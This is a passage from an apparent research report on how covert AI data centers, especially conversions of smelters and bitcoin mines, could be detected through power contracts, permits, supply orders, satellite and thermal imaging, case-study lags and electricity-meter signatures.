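If the buyer had been a privately held American company, it would not have had to make stock-market disclosures, but the commission would still have reviewed its power contract. Kenergy is the only company allowed to sell retail power at Hawesville, so any new owner who wanted 482 MW on special terms would have needed an agreement like TeraWulf's, and the commission would have had to accept it. The seller, Century, is a listed company and would have had its own reasons to report the sale, whoever the buyer was.

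The tenant would be much easier to miss. A private owner using its own chips would have no lease to announce, and one with enough cash would have no lenders waiting for a public order. Observers would probably know that a company they had never heard of had a 482 MW data center, but they would still have to find out who was behind the company, as with the Facebook subsidiary in New Mexico.

The record also contained more than the law guaranteed because the commission chose to investigate and its staff chose to ask about coolant and job titles. If the commission had let the contract take effect in May, a private owner might have left little on the record beyond the agreement itself. The agreement would still have revealed the location, the power and the fact that the customer was building a data center.

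How much a state owner could keep secret depends on who controls the grid. An American government agency buying power from Kenergy would probably still need a contract, although it would have a stronger case for secrecy. A government that owned the site and the utility and controlled the regulator could approve the project internally, with no shareholders to inform and no county to persuade. Its grid engineers would know about the load, but none of the documents that made Hawesville easy to follow would have to become public. Foreign observers would have to rely on leaks, intelligence and whatever they could see of the site.

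## What do the building work, equipment, permits and hiring give away?

AI chips need more cooling and steadier power than old industrial buildings provide, and much of the new equipment has to stand outdoors, where satellites can photograph it. Work inside the building is much harder to see. If the developer reuses an existing hall, it also skips the months of land clearing and steel framing that usually reveal a new data center.

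Many developers build new halls rather than reuse old ones. TeraWulf plans two at Hawesville, and Core Scientific is building them at Pecos. Core Scientific's site in Denton, Texas, is a better test of what a reused hall reveals, because AI chips are going into buildings there that used to hold mining machines.

### What has to change before the chips arrive

Cooling is usually the biggest job. Bajarin (2025), in *From Bitcoin to AI*, puts a typical mining rack at about 10 kW, which fans can cool, and the most powerful current AI racks at 120 to 180 kW. Anything above roughly 30 to 40 kW needs liquid cooling, with pipes to every rack and usually fans or cooling towers outside to release the heat. Refitting a mining shed this way often costs nearly as much as building from scratch.

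A smelter hall sheds heat by letting hot air rise off the cells and out through the roof. This suits bitcoin machines, which Coinmint ran in the old smelter at Massena, but does little for liquid-cooled chips. A steel mill may already have cooling towers, because arc furnaces have water-cooled walls, so towers there would be weak evidence of AI chips. Towers are also common on buildings as large as a potline hall. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, 43% of US commercial buildings above 18,500 square meters have one, against 3% of smaller ones. 10 MW of AI chips needs only about 2,000 square meters, so it could fit in one of the smaller buildings, where towers are rare.

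Most of the electrical equipment between the substation and the racks must also be removed. A smelter's rectifiers, which produce direct current, and a steel mill's furnace transformers are of little use to computers. The equipment at Bitcoin mines is closer to what AI needs, but it typically runs at 208 to 240 volts, and AI halls need 480 volts or more.

According to Bajarin, replacement medium-voltage transformers and switchgear take one to two years to arrive, and large substation transformers take two to three. A manufacturer may therefore know about a conversion long before anything appears at the site. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests using suppliers' public statements and private records to find hidden data centers. A transformer order is weak evidence because factories buy transformers too, but an order for the pumps that circulate coolant through AI racks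 would be much stronger evidence.

Bitcoin mines can stop when the power fails, but AI customers expect power to be available 99.98% to 99.995% of the time, which allows 26 to 105 minutes of downtime a year. Bajarin says operators often install backup generation of 1.2 to 2 times the critical IT load to meet that standard. For a 400 MW smelter site with 286 MW of IT power, that means 343 to 572 MW of generators, or more than a hundred machines of 3 MW each. In the United States, these generators would normally need an air-quality permit.

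Generators are becoming a less dependable sign, though. Epoch AI finds that the largest AI data centers increasingly have much less backup power than their peak load, and Hawesville will have only 10 MW of backup. Some sites use other safeguards. Applied Digital, a mining company building an AI campus at Ellendale, North Dakota, has two utility feeds there and plans to store 360,000 gallons of chilled water to keep the chips cool during a power cut (Smolaks 2025, *Crypto mines are turning into AI factories*).

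Smelters have an advantage over Bitcoin mines in power supply. A smelter needs very reliable power because a potline freezes if it loses power for too long. Hawesville has five high-voltage lines, while many mines have one or two. Adding another can take years, and a new transmission line is one of the most conspicuous signs of new load.

AI racks are also heavier than mining racks, and many mining sheds have light frames that would need strengthening. Smelters and steel mills can carry heavy loads, but their floors have pits and foundations for the old machinery. Their halls also contain carbon and metal dust, which conducts electricity and can short-circuit electronics, so the owner has to clean and seal the hall or build a closed room inside it. A satellite might show trucks hauling away scrap, but an ordinary demolition looks the same.

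Building records are much better evidence of indoor work. Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Denton TX* cites a Texas state filing for a $110 million interior fit-out of one existing building at Denton, scheduled from September 2026 to May 2027. The building has 27,678 square feet, so the job costs nearly $4,000 per square foot, far more than anyone would spend on a warehouse. The filing also describes the result as a data hall. Epoch expects the building to add about 20 MW of IT power. Texas collects these filings mainly to check access for disabled people, but this one also discloses the size, cost and dates of a conversion that might barely change the outside of the building.

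Remote Bitcoin mines often lack the fast fiber connections that AI customers want. Installing new fiber requires trenches, permits for work along roads and an order with a network company. But new fiber alone is poor evidence of an AI data center. Big Rivers, for example, is adding fiber at Hawesville for its fault relays.

Hiring is easier to interpret. Bajarin says a converted mine needs data center engineers, network and storage specialists, and people who keep large clusters running, among other staff. Job advertisements are public, and one for a liquid-cooling technician at the address of a closed smelter would be an excellent lead. But there may be few such advertisements, since TeraWulf expects only about 95 permanent jobs at Hawesville. Two of the eight proposals for international agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include monitoring where AI researchers work. That could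 reveal a secret project without locating its data center, because researchers can use computers hundreds of miles away.

| Work | Traces | Who can see them |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling | Fans, chillers and towers; water permits; orders for pumps | Satellite analysts, water regulators, suppliers |
| Power distribution | New transformers outdoors; equipment orders | Satellite analysts, the utility, suppliers |
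| Backup power | Rows of generators; air permits | Satellite analysts, anyone who searches the permits |
| Floors and dust control | Building filings; scrap leaving the site | Local officials, contractors, the public if filings are online |
| Fiber | Trenches; road permits; network orders | Network companies, road authorities |
| Staffing | Job advertisements; hiring fairs | Anyone looking for work in the area |

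The cost alone makes such a project hard to keep secret. Bajarin estimates that a Bitcoin mine costs a few hundred thousand dollars per megawatt to build, and a liquid-cooled AI site $6 million to $8 million. At that price, 286 MW of IT capacity would cost $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, excluding chips. A private company would probably need lenders, who would want to know what they were financing, though a government might not need to borrow.

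### Measuring a data center from its fans

Epoch AI often starts with a vague lead and then looks for buildings of a familiar design. After reading that Amazon had data centers somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, its researchers searched satellite images of the county and found a large area of cleared land with buildings like those at an Amazon site in Indiana. In New Albany, Ohio, they found Amazon and Microsoft sites while looking for one of Meta's.

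To turn fans into megawatts, Epoch uses a statistical model based on the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, which gives the capacity of each unit. The next step is:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

The overhead arises because the cooling system also removes heat from power supplies and lights. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each, from which the model estimated 210.5 MW of cooling. A permit listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute. At the standard 3 gallons per minute per ton of cooling, that is 48,160 tons, or about 212 MW. In other cases Epoch could check, the model's estimate was 77% to 118% of the comparison figure.

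The model can give a badly wrong estimate if the analyst misidentifies the equipment. Epoch at first mistook air-cooled condensers on a building at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size. Old industrial sites could cause similar mistakes, because an analyst might count a steel mill's cooling towers that no longer run. An analyst might also mistake a neighbor's electrical equipment for part of the data center. The Denton site, for example, is near a 225 MW gas-fired power plant, according to Lockwood's *AI datacenters*.

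Epoch therefore compares several sources where it can. Estimates of the total power of each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene ranged from 139 to 190 MW across six sources, and Epoch settled on 147 MW.

Some data centers, even at gigawatt scale, have no outdoor cooling equipment to count. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* says the campus, like many of Amazon's data centers, cools its chips directly with air. Epoch had to use regulatory filings, chip efficiency and third-party reports as well as images. It expects this design to become less practical as chips are packed more tightly, but for now it is a serious exception to the rule that outdoor cooling equipment is the best visual sign of a data center.

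Epoch AI's coverage of data centers has grown quickly. The project started in November 2025 with 13 American sites, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reported at the time that those sites held about 15% of the AI computing that chipmakers had delivered worldwide. By September 16, 2026, Epoch AI covered 86 sites and an estimated 44% of the worldwide total. In late November it listed 96 sites with 15.1 GW of IT power, and the estimated share for December 3 was 46%.

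Epoch, working mostly from public sources, has therefore roughly tripled its coverage in 13 months. The 96 data centers on its list are mostly large, averaging 157 MW of IT power, so 46% isn't the chance that Epoch would find any given data center. At least two converted Bitcoin mines, Denton and Helios, are on the list despite their old grid connections.

### Ajman and Colossus

The Federation of American Scientists compared satellite images with company statements about a 100 MW data center that the developer Khazna is building in Ajman, United Arab Emirates. Khazna announced on October 15, 2024, that it had broken ground. A free satellite image from the day before showed the outline of the site and a dark strip of disturbed earth, so the announcement was accurate. An earlier image, from May 3, showed two fenced construction yards and some storage units, but nothing to suggest a data center.

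Khazna's next claim fits the images less well. On April 21, 2025, it reported that the steel structures were complete. On April 3, the builders hadn't finished the foundations, and what looks like the steel frame was only nearing completion on August 22. The Federation acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". Khazna had also promised to be operating by the third quarter of 2025, but it later gave December 2026 as the date for the first phase, which fits the images much better.

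Ajman was a bare site, so the analysts could watch every stage of construction. The Federation lists eight: clearing the site, laying out the hall, foundations, steel frame, roof, cladding, cooling and substations, and commissioning. A conversion inside a standing hall could begin at the seventh stage, with cooling and substations. The Federation also suggests using images of the foundations to estimate how many rows of racks a building will hold, which is impossible if the building already has a roof.

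In the Federation's other case, xAI's Colossus in Memphis, much is still visible even though xAI installed it in a former Electrolux appliance factory. According to the Federation, the main hall might not be identifiable on its own, since it is a large building with a flat white roof. The equipment around it identifies it. An image from October 19, 2025, shows three substations, gas turbines, backup generators, cooling towers and rows of chillers. Epoch's estimates for the site ranged from about 200 to 500 MW, compared with a published capacity of 300 MW.

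According to the Federation, xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines, but aerial photographs taken in spring 2025 showed 35. After local complaints, xAI began removing the extra ones. In July it got approval for 15 permanent turbines, and the October image showed 12.

Colossus is only a partial guide to what a converted smelter would look like. The existing substation supplied 8 MW, less than 3% of the 300 MW the site needed, so xAI reused a building but had to bring in nearly all its power. The Hawesville project is keeping the old high-voltage lines but putting up new buildings. A site that could reuse both would not need the new substations and turbines that made Colossus conspicuous, but it would still have to get rid of the heat.

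### Clymer's image classifier

Researchers who examined Ajman and Colossus knew where to look. Joshua Clymer worked on a harder problem, recognizing data centers in satellite images with a classifier (a program that sorts images into categories). Koopmanschap and Barten report that his 2025 classifier identified every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed four smaller ones, with capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. They base their view that satellites reliably find data centers above 10 MW on this test.

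The 10 MW boundary is imprecise. The four sites the classifier missed were the only ones in the sample below 10 MW, and none was between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the real limit could be anywhere in that range or somewhat above it. The classifier found every larger site, but Koopmanschap and Barten don't say how many there were, and a perfect score on a small sample proves little. If there were 20, for example, finding all of them would still be compatible with a true detection rate of about 86%.

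They also don't mention any converted industrial buildings in the sample, so the result isn't evidence that the classifier would recognize a data center in a smelter hall. Scher and Thiergart warn that data centers may be hard to distinguish from other industrial buildings by satellite, and say cooling is the likely difference.

Koopmanschap and Barten give no false-alarm rate, which would matter a great deal in a search of a whole country. If a classifier wrongly flagged 1% of 100,000 large industrial buildings, analysts would have 1,000 false leads to check. There are so few closed smelters in the United States that a person could look at every one several times a year without a classifier.

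### What heat can show

An ordinary satellite image can show that a data center has all its equipment but not whether the equipment is running. Thermal cameras help because almost all the electricity that computers use turns into heat. They should work best at a closed smelter, which is about as warm as its surroundings, so the cooling equipment for hundreds of megawatts of computing would stand out. Scher and Thiergart expect a working data center to stay within a narrow temperature range all day because the chips and their cooling run constantly.

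At Helios, a former bitcoin mine, the first AI building looked finished in an image from June 17, 2026, but there was still construction around it and Epoch AI didn't mark it as operational, according to Epoch's *Coreweave Helios*. Thermal drone images showed hot fans on July 31, according to SynMax's *Drone Imagery Confirms Helios 1 DC01 at Afton Is Operational* (2026). A commercial database still listed the building as due to start on November 30.

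SynMax sells this kind of monitoring, and its account overdramatizes the discovery, because Galaxy had already reported the first phase running in early July. The flight is still good independent confirmation. SynMax also says its satellite system had fewer changes to flag because Helios already had buildings and a power connection, a point that applies to conversions generally. Very little moved at the site in May and June.

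Heat is less informative when the old plant also gave off a lot of it. In December 2025 SatVu, which sells thermal satellite images, published one of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas (SatVu, 2025). At a resolution of 3.5 meters, it showed which chillers and transformers were active. But mining machines and AI chips both turn their electricity into heat, so one such image isn't enough to distinguish them. A series of images might reveal a conversion, because a hall would go cold during its refit and then warm up again, perhaps with the heat leaving through different equipment.

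A smelter should be easier to distinguish from computers. Roughly half of its electricity goes into separating aluminum from oxygen, so a 400 MW smelter gives off perhaps 200 MW of it as heat, while 400 MW of computing gives off nearly all 400 MW. The smelter's heat also leaves mainly through the roof of a very long hall, not through banks of fans. The dip in demand during the switch would leave the hall cold, perhaps for months. An arc furnace heats up and cools down with every batch of steel, so steady heat would be a change there too. These are predictions from physics, not measurements. DataCentreNews UK reports that SatVu plans to apply its method to steel and cement plants.

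A mixed site is the hardest to detect from its heat. In the earlier example, 40 MW of computers run beside a plant drawing 360 MW. If the plant is a smelter, it gives off about 180 MW of heat from its electricity, and the computers raise that by 22%. If the smelter cuts its own power by 40 MW to make room for them, the total rises by only about 11%. An analyst probably couldn't measure the total heat accurately enough to notice either increase. A new row of hot fans beside a building that used to be cold would be easier to spot, although factories also have chillers and compressors.

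Drones can get close enough to clarify some of this, but unlike satellites, they need access to the airspace, which a government can refuse. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends combining infrared images with inspections of suspicious sites. Hot fans that a smelter's owner couldn't explain would be a good reason to request an inspection.

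## How long did bitcoin-mine conversions go unnoticed between 2023 and 2025?

Core Scientific, Galaxy and IREN each left a public trace of AI plans at a Texas bitcoin mine two to four months before construction began. Independent confirmation took longer, and at Core Scientific's Denton site it came about nine months after the first AI capacity started running. However, these companies had reason to publicize their plans because they wanted tenants and investors, and no lag can be calculated for conversions that remain undetected.

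### Two lags

The construction lag is the time from the first building work to the first public trace of the AI project, such as a council request, a permit or a press release. The AI-load lag is the time from when AI computers first draw power to when someone outside the company identifies them.

The delay in noticing construction can be very different from the delay in noticing that computing has started. Builders need permits and disturb the ground, so outsiders may learn about a project early. But a finished hall looks much the same from above whether or not its chips are running, so outsiders may not know for months when the computing started. With an indoor refit, they might miss the construction but later notice the hot fans.

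Both lags can also be negative. If a company announces a conversion in March and starts digging in June, the construction lag is minus three months. This is common among companies that need a tenant's signature or a lender's money before they can build. A negative lag is not evidence that outsiders can detect conversions, because the company announced the conversion itself.

The AI-load lag also depends on what counts as identification. If outsiders can take the company's word, the lag is negative at almost every site below. It is more useful here to require that outsiders have an image showing that the AI building was finished or running, because only that rule could apply to an owner who said nothing.

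### Seven sites

Most dates for construction and first AI capacity come from Epoch AI's site records. "Unknown" means that those records, the local reporting and the company statements used here give no date, not that the company kept it secret.

| Site and developer | First public trace | Building work starts | First AI capacity | Tenant made public | First outside image of a finished or running AI building |
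|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ellendale, North Dakota (Applied Digital) | Unknown | October 31, 2023 | October 27, 2025 (50 MW) | CoreWeave, May 28, 2025 | March 27, 2026 |
| Abilene, Texas (Crusoe) | January 2025 at the latest | May 31, 2024 | About September 26, 2025 (103 MW) | OpenAI, January 2025 | September 26, 2025 |
| Marble, North Carolina (Core Scientific) | December 12, 2024 at the latest | August 2024 | Unknown | CoreWeave, around December 2024 | Unknown |
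| Lake Mariner, New York (TeraWulf) | Unknown | October 1, 2024 | By September 30, 2025 (22.5 MW) | Core42, date unknown | March 2, 2026 |
| Denton, Texas (Core Scientific) | August 2024 | November 1, 2024 | May 31, 2025 (8 MW) | CoreWeave, February 2025 at the latest | February 23, 2026 |
| Helios, Texas (Galaxy) | February 6, 2025 | May 31, 2025 | Early July 2026 | CoreWeave, March 2025 | July 31, 2026 |
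| Childress, Texas (IREN) | March 2025 | June 2025 | August 2026 | Microsoft, date unknown | Unknown |

"Conversion" is a loose word for some of these sites. At Denton and Marble, AI computers went into old buildings, while Ellendale and Lake Mariner got new halls. Abilene was first planned for mining but became an AI site.

The dates give these intervals:

| Site | Work to first public trace | Work to first AI capacity | AI capacity to outside image |
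|---|---|---|---|
| Ellendale | Unknown | 24 months | 5 months |
| Abilene | At most 8 months | 16 months | About 0 |
| Marble | At most 4.5 months | Unknown | Unknown |
| Lake Mariner | Unknown | 12 months | 5 months |
| Denton | −2 to −3 months | 7 months | 9 months |
| Helios | About −4 months | 13 months | Under 1 month |
| Childress | About −3 months | 14 months | Unknown |

### Why the plans came out early

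Denton's conversion is the best documented because the city owns both the land and the electric utility. In August 2024, Core Scientific asked the city council for two more acres for backup generators and heat exchangers. A utility manager said the equipment was for AI computers. The council also heard that AI computing would start between April and July 2025, according to KERA News' *Goodbye, crypto; hello, AI* (2024). The first 8 MW started on May 31, so anyone who followed that meeting had a good estimate of the date nine months ahead.

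Core Scientific returned in November to convert the whole site. Its power agreement had to change because the mine had cut its demand when electricity was expensive, and the AI computers would not. The utility also said the last phase would need two new substations and rerouted transmission lines. So even at a working mine with its own supply, the project as a whole produced the usual signals of a new electrical load.

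Core Scientific (2025) named CoreWeave as the Denton tenant in a February 26 press release, which it also filed with the securities regulator. The release describes a 70 MW expansion that brought the site to just over 260 MW, so CoreWeave had probably already agreed to take space there.

The first signs of conversion at Helios were a subsidiary registered in January 2025 and a generator permit application dated February 6, according to *The Machine That Builds the Machine*, an infrastructure newsletter. The application was a good lead because mines rarely have backup generators. CoreWeave signed its lease in March, according to Baxtel's *Galaxy*, and Galaxy began clearing land at the end of May.

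IREN announced a 75 MW AI data center at Childress in March 2025, according to the directory Data Center Map. Baxtel's *IREN* dates the start of construction to June 2025 and Microsoft's acceptance of the first building to August 2026.

Marble is a more interesting case because the conversion seems to have started before it was reported. Core Scientific began switching this former thread factory from mining to AI in August 2024. The Cherokee Scout, a local newspaper, reported the change after a town board meeting on December 12. At the meeting, the plant manager asked for a sewer connection because an AI site needs more staff, who need toilets, showers and a kitchen. The manager told the board that the plant would join one of the world's biggest AI systems and offered more detail in closed session.

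The lag at Marble may have been much shorter than four and a half months. Core Scientific had announced its contracts with CoreWeave earlier that year, and the county already had site plans and a demolition permit on file, though the newspaper didn't report when they were filed. The lag at Abilene may also have been shorter than the eight months between May 2024, when Crusoe started clearing land, and January 2025, when OpenAI announced its Stargate program. One source in Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* is an air-permit application for the first two buildings, which may well be older than the announcement. The site had a 200 MW substation from 2022, but an observer who noticed it then would have had no reason to connect it with OpenAI.

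At Ellendale, North Dakota, Applied Digital started its first AI building in October 2023 and reported its first CoreWeave lease in a securities filing 19 months later, according to Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Ellendale ND*. CoreWeave hadn't leased anything there when construction began, so a tenant may have gone unreported for only part of those 19 months.

CoreWeave rents its chips to other companies, and it is still uncertain who uses them at any of its three sites in Texas and North Dakota. Epoch AI rates OpenAI as the likely user at Denton, but calls that speculative at Ellendale and Helios.

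### Why outside confirmation came late

The delays of five to nine months at Ellendale, Lake Mariner and Denton probably arose because nobody urgently needed new satellite images, and had little to do with how hard the buildings were to recognize. The companies had already said what they were building, and Epoch AI lists only two high-resolution images each for Denton and Ellendale, compared with five for Abilene.

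These figures also use the date of the image, but someone still had to interpret the image and publish the finding. Epoch launched its public database on November 4, 2025, so the earliest it could have listed Denton there was 157 days after the site's first AI capacity, however easy the site was to spot. Many entries added later record earlier events.

Abilene's lag of about zero is partly circular because Epoch dated the first building to September 26, 2025, from a satellite image taken that day. The image showed the building complete, with cars parked neatly outside, and Crusoe announced on September 30 that the first phase was live. The image would have looked much the same if the chips had started running two weeks earlier.

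Helios is a better test because the evidence of operation came from heat. Epoch AI could see generator pads and steel frames for chillers in August 2025. In April 2026 the building looked nearly finished, but Epoch found no clear sign that it was operating. SynMax's drone recorded hot fans on July 31, within about four weeks of Galaxy's report that the first phase was running. Outsiders had known the building's location and purpose for over a year before they could confirm that it was operating.

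### Lake Mariner

TeraWulf's Lake Mariner campus is on the shore of Lake Ontario, at a coal-fired power plant that closed in 2020. The plant had two 345 kV transmission lines, and TeraWulf mined bitcoin there before adding AI, according to Data Center Frontier's *TeraWulf’s Lake Mariner Campus*.

Mining continued after the AI computers arrived. On September 30, 2025, TeraWulf reported 245 MW of mining capacity and 22.5 MW of AI capacity in operation. Epoch AI's *Fluidstack Lake Mariner* uses the AI figure to date the first AI building. AI was about 8% of the total (22.5 / 267.5). As at other sites with a shared power supply, outsiders could hardly have detected the change from total demand, and they knew the split because TeraWulf published it.

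Confirmation came faster for the third AI building, which the company calls CB3. TeraWulf cleared the land in June 2025 and said in February 2026 that it expected to switch the building on by mid-May. Epoch AI's *Anthropic Lake Mariner* reports that a drone video commissioned from a company called RAAD showed several cooling units working on May 8. Epoch estimates that the whole building was operating by May 31. Drone operators could use TeraWulf's announced date to decide when to fly, but a secretive owner wouldn't publish one.

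Epoch has been much less certain about the chips than about the power. In July 2026 it projected that CB3 and the next two buildings would hold about 974,000 H100-equivalents when complete. In August it projected 527,000 for the same buildings, with the same 378 MW of IT power. Observers can agree about a site's location, power and probable user and still be wrong about its computing capacity by a factor of almost two.

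Equipment suppliers knew about such projects earlier than any satellite analyst could. TeraWulf gives companies like Schneider Electric, which supplied power and cooling equipment for Lake Mariner, rolling forecasts of its needs for the next 12 to 18 months. That is as long as the whole construction period at most sites in the table.

### Applied Digital's undisclosed site

None of these companies was trying very hard to hide a location, though Applied Digital briefly tried to with a later project. On January 22, 2026, Applied Digital (2026) announced that it had broken ground on Delta Forge 1, a campus drawing 430 MW from the grid, with up to 300 MW of critical IT load, but gave its location only as a southern U.S. market.

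Wes Cummins, the chief executive, denied hiding anything. He said that small towns weren't ready for national media attention and that the company would name the place by February, according to Tom's Hardware's *New AI data center buildout being done in secret location*.

The same day, the local news article *England negotiating with digital infrastructure firm* (Butler, 2026) reported that independent sources had identified "Project Lightning" as an Applied Digital proposal for 672 acres near Boyce, Louisiana. The company had bought the land in December, a sale that another local outlet, Cenla Update, reported first. On January 6, it had registered a company called APLD ALX-1, and APLD is Applied Digital's stock ticker.

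Local officials also failed to hide the company's name. England Authority's *Resolution No. 001-2026* (2026), a draft from the local development district, refers only to "a Company". But it gives the latitude and longitude of the site's surveyed boundaries, and a leftover drafting note says that Applied Digital would provide the description of an access road.

More evidence followed over the next few months:

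- On March 16, Lowe (2026), in *Could Rapides Parish be home to Louisiana’s next big data center project?*, tied Applied Digital to the site through the land purchase, the special district and job advertisements in nearby Alexandria.
- On March 25, Rapides Parish Journal's *Construction at Boyce data center site along I-49* (2026) described a white construction tent that drivers could see from the highway. Officials had also reclassified the land from agricultural to industrial, and its assessed value had risen from $257,350 to about $25.3 million.
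- For its April 23 meeting, the England Authority (2026) published an agenda that named Applied Digital beside Project Lightning.

None of these local reports used the name Delta Forge 1, so a reader had to match Butler's article with the company's press release. This wasn't difficult, because both described an Applied Digital project in the South with about 200 permanent jobs on several hundred acres. State officials confirmed the match on May 26, according to *$3.6 billion AI data center campus planned for Rapides Parish* (Muller, 2026). That was 124 days after the press release and almost three months later than Cummins had promised.

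Site work began in January 2026, according to Louisiana Economic Development's *Central Louisiana Secures $3.6 Billion Applied Digital AI Factory Campus*. The land sale had become visible in December, so the construction lag was again slightly negative.

The secrecy worked much better before the sale. Some officials signed nondisclosure agreements in December 2024, and residents didn't start hearing rumors of a project until late 2025, according to Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* (2026). So the company could negotiate fairly privately for about a year. Such agreements are common. Sociologist Eric Bonds and a research partner found them in at least 25 of the 31 data center projects they surveyed in Virginia.

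People involved have given different accounts of who wanted the secrecy. In January, Cummins said the matter was sensitive for the towns, not the company. Ralph Hennessy, who runs the England Authority, later told NPR that Applied Digital had required the agreements. Cummins then said the main reason was securities law, under which a new campus is inside information until a listed company announces it. A desire to avoid local opposition would also explain the secrecy. At a town hall in June, residents booed when they learned that the environmental study would stay private.

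The company behind Delta Forge 1 had cooperative officials, a code name and signed agreements, but the local newspaper reported the site's location within a day of the project's announcement. The case is weaker evidence about whether conversions can be hidden, because Delta Forge 1 is being built on farmland. The land sale, the survey, the new tax class and the tent all came from turning a field into a building site. A miner who already owned the land and sheds would have had less to register, and observers would have depended more on job advertisements, permits and people like the plant manager at Marble.

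### The conversions that aren't in the table

Core Scientific, TeraWulf, Applied Digital, IREN and Galaxy all trade on Nasdaq. They have to report major contracts, and they also want to, because a lease with CoreWeave or Microsoft helps them raise money. Crusoe, which is private, built Abilene for Oracle and OpenAI, whose announcement drew worldwide attention.

Researchers find many sites through such publicity. A site whose private owner used its own chips and wanted no publicity would be less likely to appear in Epoch's database, and a conversion that nobody detected would not appear at all. The average lag among known conversions would therefore be the same however many stayed hidden.

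Clymer's test of a satellite classifier avoided this problem because Clymer knew where all the data centers in the sample were and could count the ones the classifier missed. A researcher could do something similar for mines by checking what each of the 137 sites on the Energy Information Administration's 2024 list does now. The share that had switched to AI without publicity would be better evidence about detection than the well-publicized cases.

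Two independent searches would also help estimate how many conversions were missed. Suppose one team finds 40 conversions, another finds 30, and 24 are on both lists. The second team found 60% of the first team's sites, so if that is its usual success rate, there are about 50 conversions (30 / 0.6). Together the teams found 46, which leaves about four missing. But the method assumes that the teams' chances of finding a site are unrelated. If both read the same press releases, they will find the same publicized sites and miss the others, so the estimate will be too low.

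The construction times are more useful than the lags for thinking about a secret program, because they depend less on publicity. The conversions took 7 to 24 months from the first building work to the first AI capacity. Denton was fastest, perhaps because Core Scientific reused buildings, but its first stage was only 8 MW and it took 14 months to reach 67 MW. A government could build faster by spending more, or build more slowly to attract less attention. Either way, there would be some period of construction and deliveries when an intelligence service could notice something.

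These lags don't show how long a secret conversion would go unnoticed. The negative lags depend on announcements and public filings, which a secret program would avoid where it could. The positive lags come from researchers who had few images and little reason to hurry. A government that suspected a particular mine could photograph it every week and detect a conversion much sooner, but without that suspicion it might take much longer.

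Even a five-month delay could be long enough to miss an entire training run. The first stage at Ellendale had 50 MW of IT power, slightly more than the 48 MW needed for the 90-day training run of 10²⁶ operations in the earlier H100 example. If such a run had started when that capacity became ready, on October 27, 2025, it would have ended on January 25, 2026, two months before Epoch's first recorded satellite image of the finished building.

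## Can electricity meters tell AI training from a smelter, an arc furnace or a bitcoin mine?

Meter readings averaged over 15 minutes are enough to identify an arc furnace, but a smelter, a bitcoin mine and an AI cluster all show nearly flat power use at that resolution. Several readings a second are probably enough to identify AI training too, because thousands of chips raise and lower their power together. Utilities have recorders this fast, but mainly for studying faults. AI inference is much harder to recognize, however often readings are taken.

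| Load | Within a few seconds | Minutes to hours | Weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smelter | Steady | Flat | Flat |
| Arc furnace | Large, irregular swings | On and off with each batch | Stops for maintenance or weak orders |
| Bitcoin mine | Steady | Flat, with sudden drops when power is expensive | Depends on power and bitcoin prices |
| AI training | Large, regular swings | Mostly flat, with short dips and restarts | Flat until the run ends |
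| AI inference | Small, irregular changes | Rises and falls with users' demand | Daily and weekly cycles |

### Smelters and arc furnaces

A smelter's load is the steadiest of the five. Its power is the current through the potline multiplied by the voltage across it. For example, a potline of 360 cells at 4.3 volts each needs about 1,550 volts and draws 400 MW at 258,000 amperes. Operators hold the current almost constant, so power varies mainly with voltage. If a cell runs short of raw material, its voltage can jump to around 30 volts, which adds about 7 MW, less than 2% of the site's load, until the control system corrects it, usually within minutes.

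The potline does produce a signal at much higher frequencies. The smelter's rectifiers convert the grid's alternating current, which runs at 60 cycles a second in North America, into direct current. They draw current in steps instead of a smooth wave, which adds weaker currents, called harmonics, at multiples of 60 cycles a second. A rectifier that takes *p* steps per cycle mainly produces harmonics numbered *p* − 1, *p* + 1, 2*p* − 1, 2*p* + 1 and so on. With 12 steps, the strongest are the 11th and 13th, at 660 and 780 cycles a second. Smelters often combine several rectifiers to get 48 steps or more, which weakens the harmonics and moves the first pair up to the 47th and 49th or higher.

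Computers' power supplies produce a different mix of harmonics from a smelter's potline, so a change in a site's harmonics would be good evidence that somebody had replaced the potline. Electricity bills usually don't account for harmonics, but that could change. A witness in a Missouri rate case proposed measuring them so that large customers pay for the problems their harmonics cause, and staff of the Missouri Public Service Commission shared the concern.

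An arc furnace's power draw jumps irregularly several times a second, fast enough to make lamps in nearby houses flicker. The swings shrink once the scrap has melted into a flat pool. A furnace that melts 150 tons of scrap at 0.4 MWh per ton uses 60 MWh per batch. If the power is on for 45 minutes of every hour, the furnace averages 80 MW while it melts and draws nearly nothing between batches. A 15-minute meter would show a repeating pattern of three high readings and one low one, unlike the load from any kind of computing.

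### Why training stands out

A 400 MW bitcoin mine has more than 100,000 machines, each drawing about 3.5 kW and running independently, so the fluctuations in their power draw mostly cancel out. If *N* machines vary independently, their total draw varies by 1/√*N* as much as a single machine's, in percentage terms. If 10,000 machines each vary by 40%, the total varies by 0.4% (40% / √10,000), but it would vary by the full 40% if they all rose and fell together.

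Chips training an AI model work in step, whereas servers doing ordinary data center work are busy at different times, as Nvidia's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI* explains. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, 2025) includes power readings from a large training job on H100 servers, which outsiders rarely see. The chips draw close to their maximum power while they compute and can fall almost to idle while they exchange results. Most of the variation in the readings was between 0.2 and 3 cycles a second, and the swings at a single data center can reach tens of megawatts.

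Grid engineers worry about these swings because power plants and long transmission lines have natural frequencies, and a load that swings at one of those frequencies can make oscillations worse. In January 2019, a faulty power plant in Florida caused grid oscillations that stopped only when the plant went out of service. Choukse and colleagues put the source at about 200 MW and note that a large training job could exceed that.

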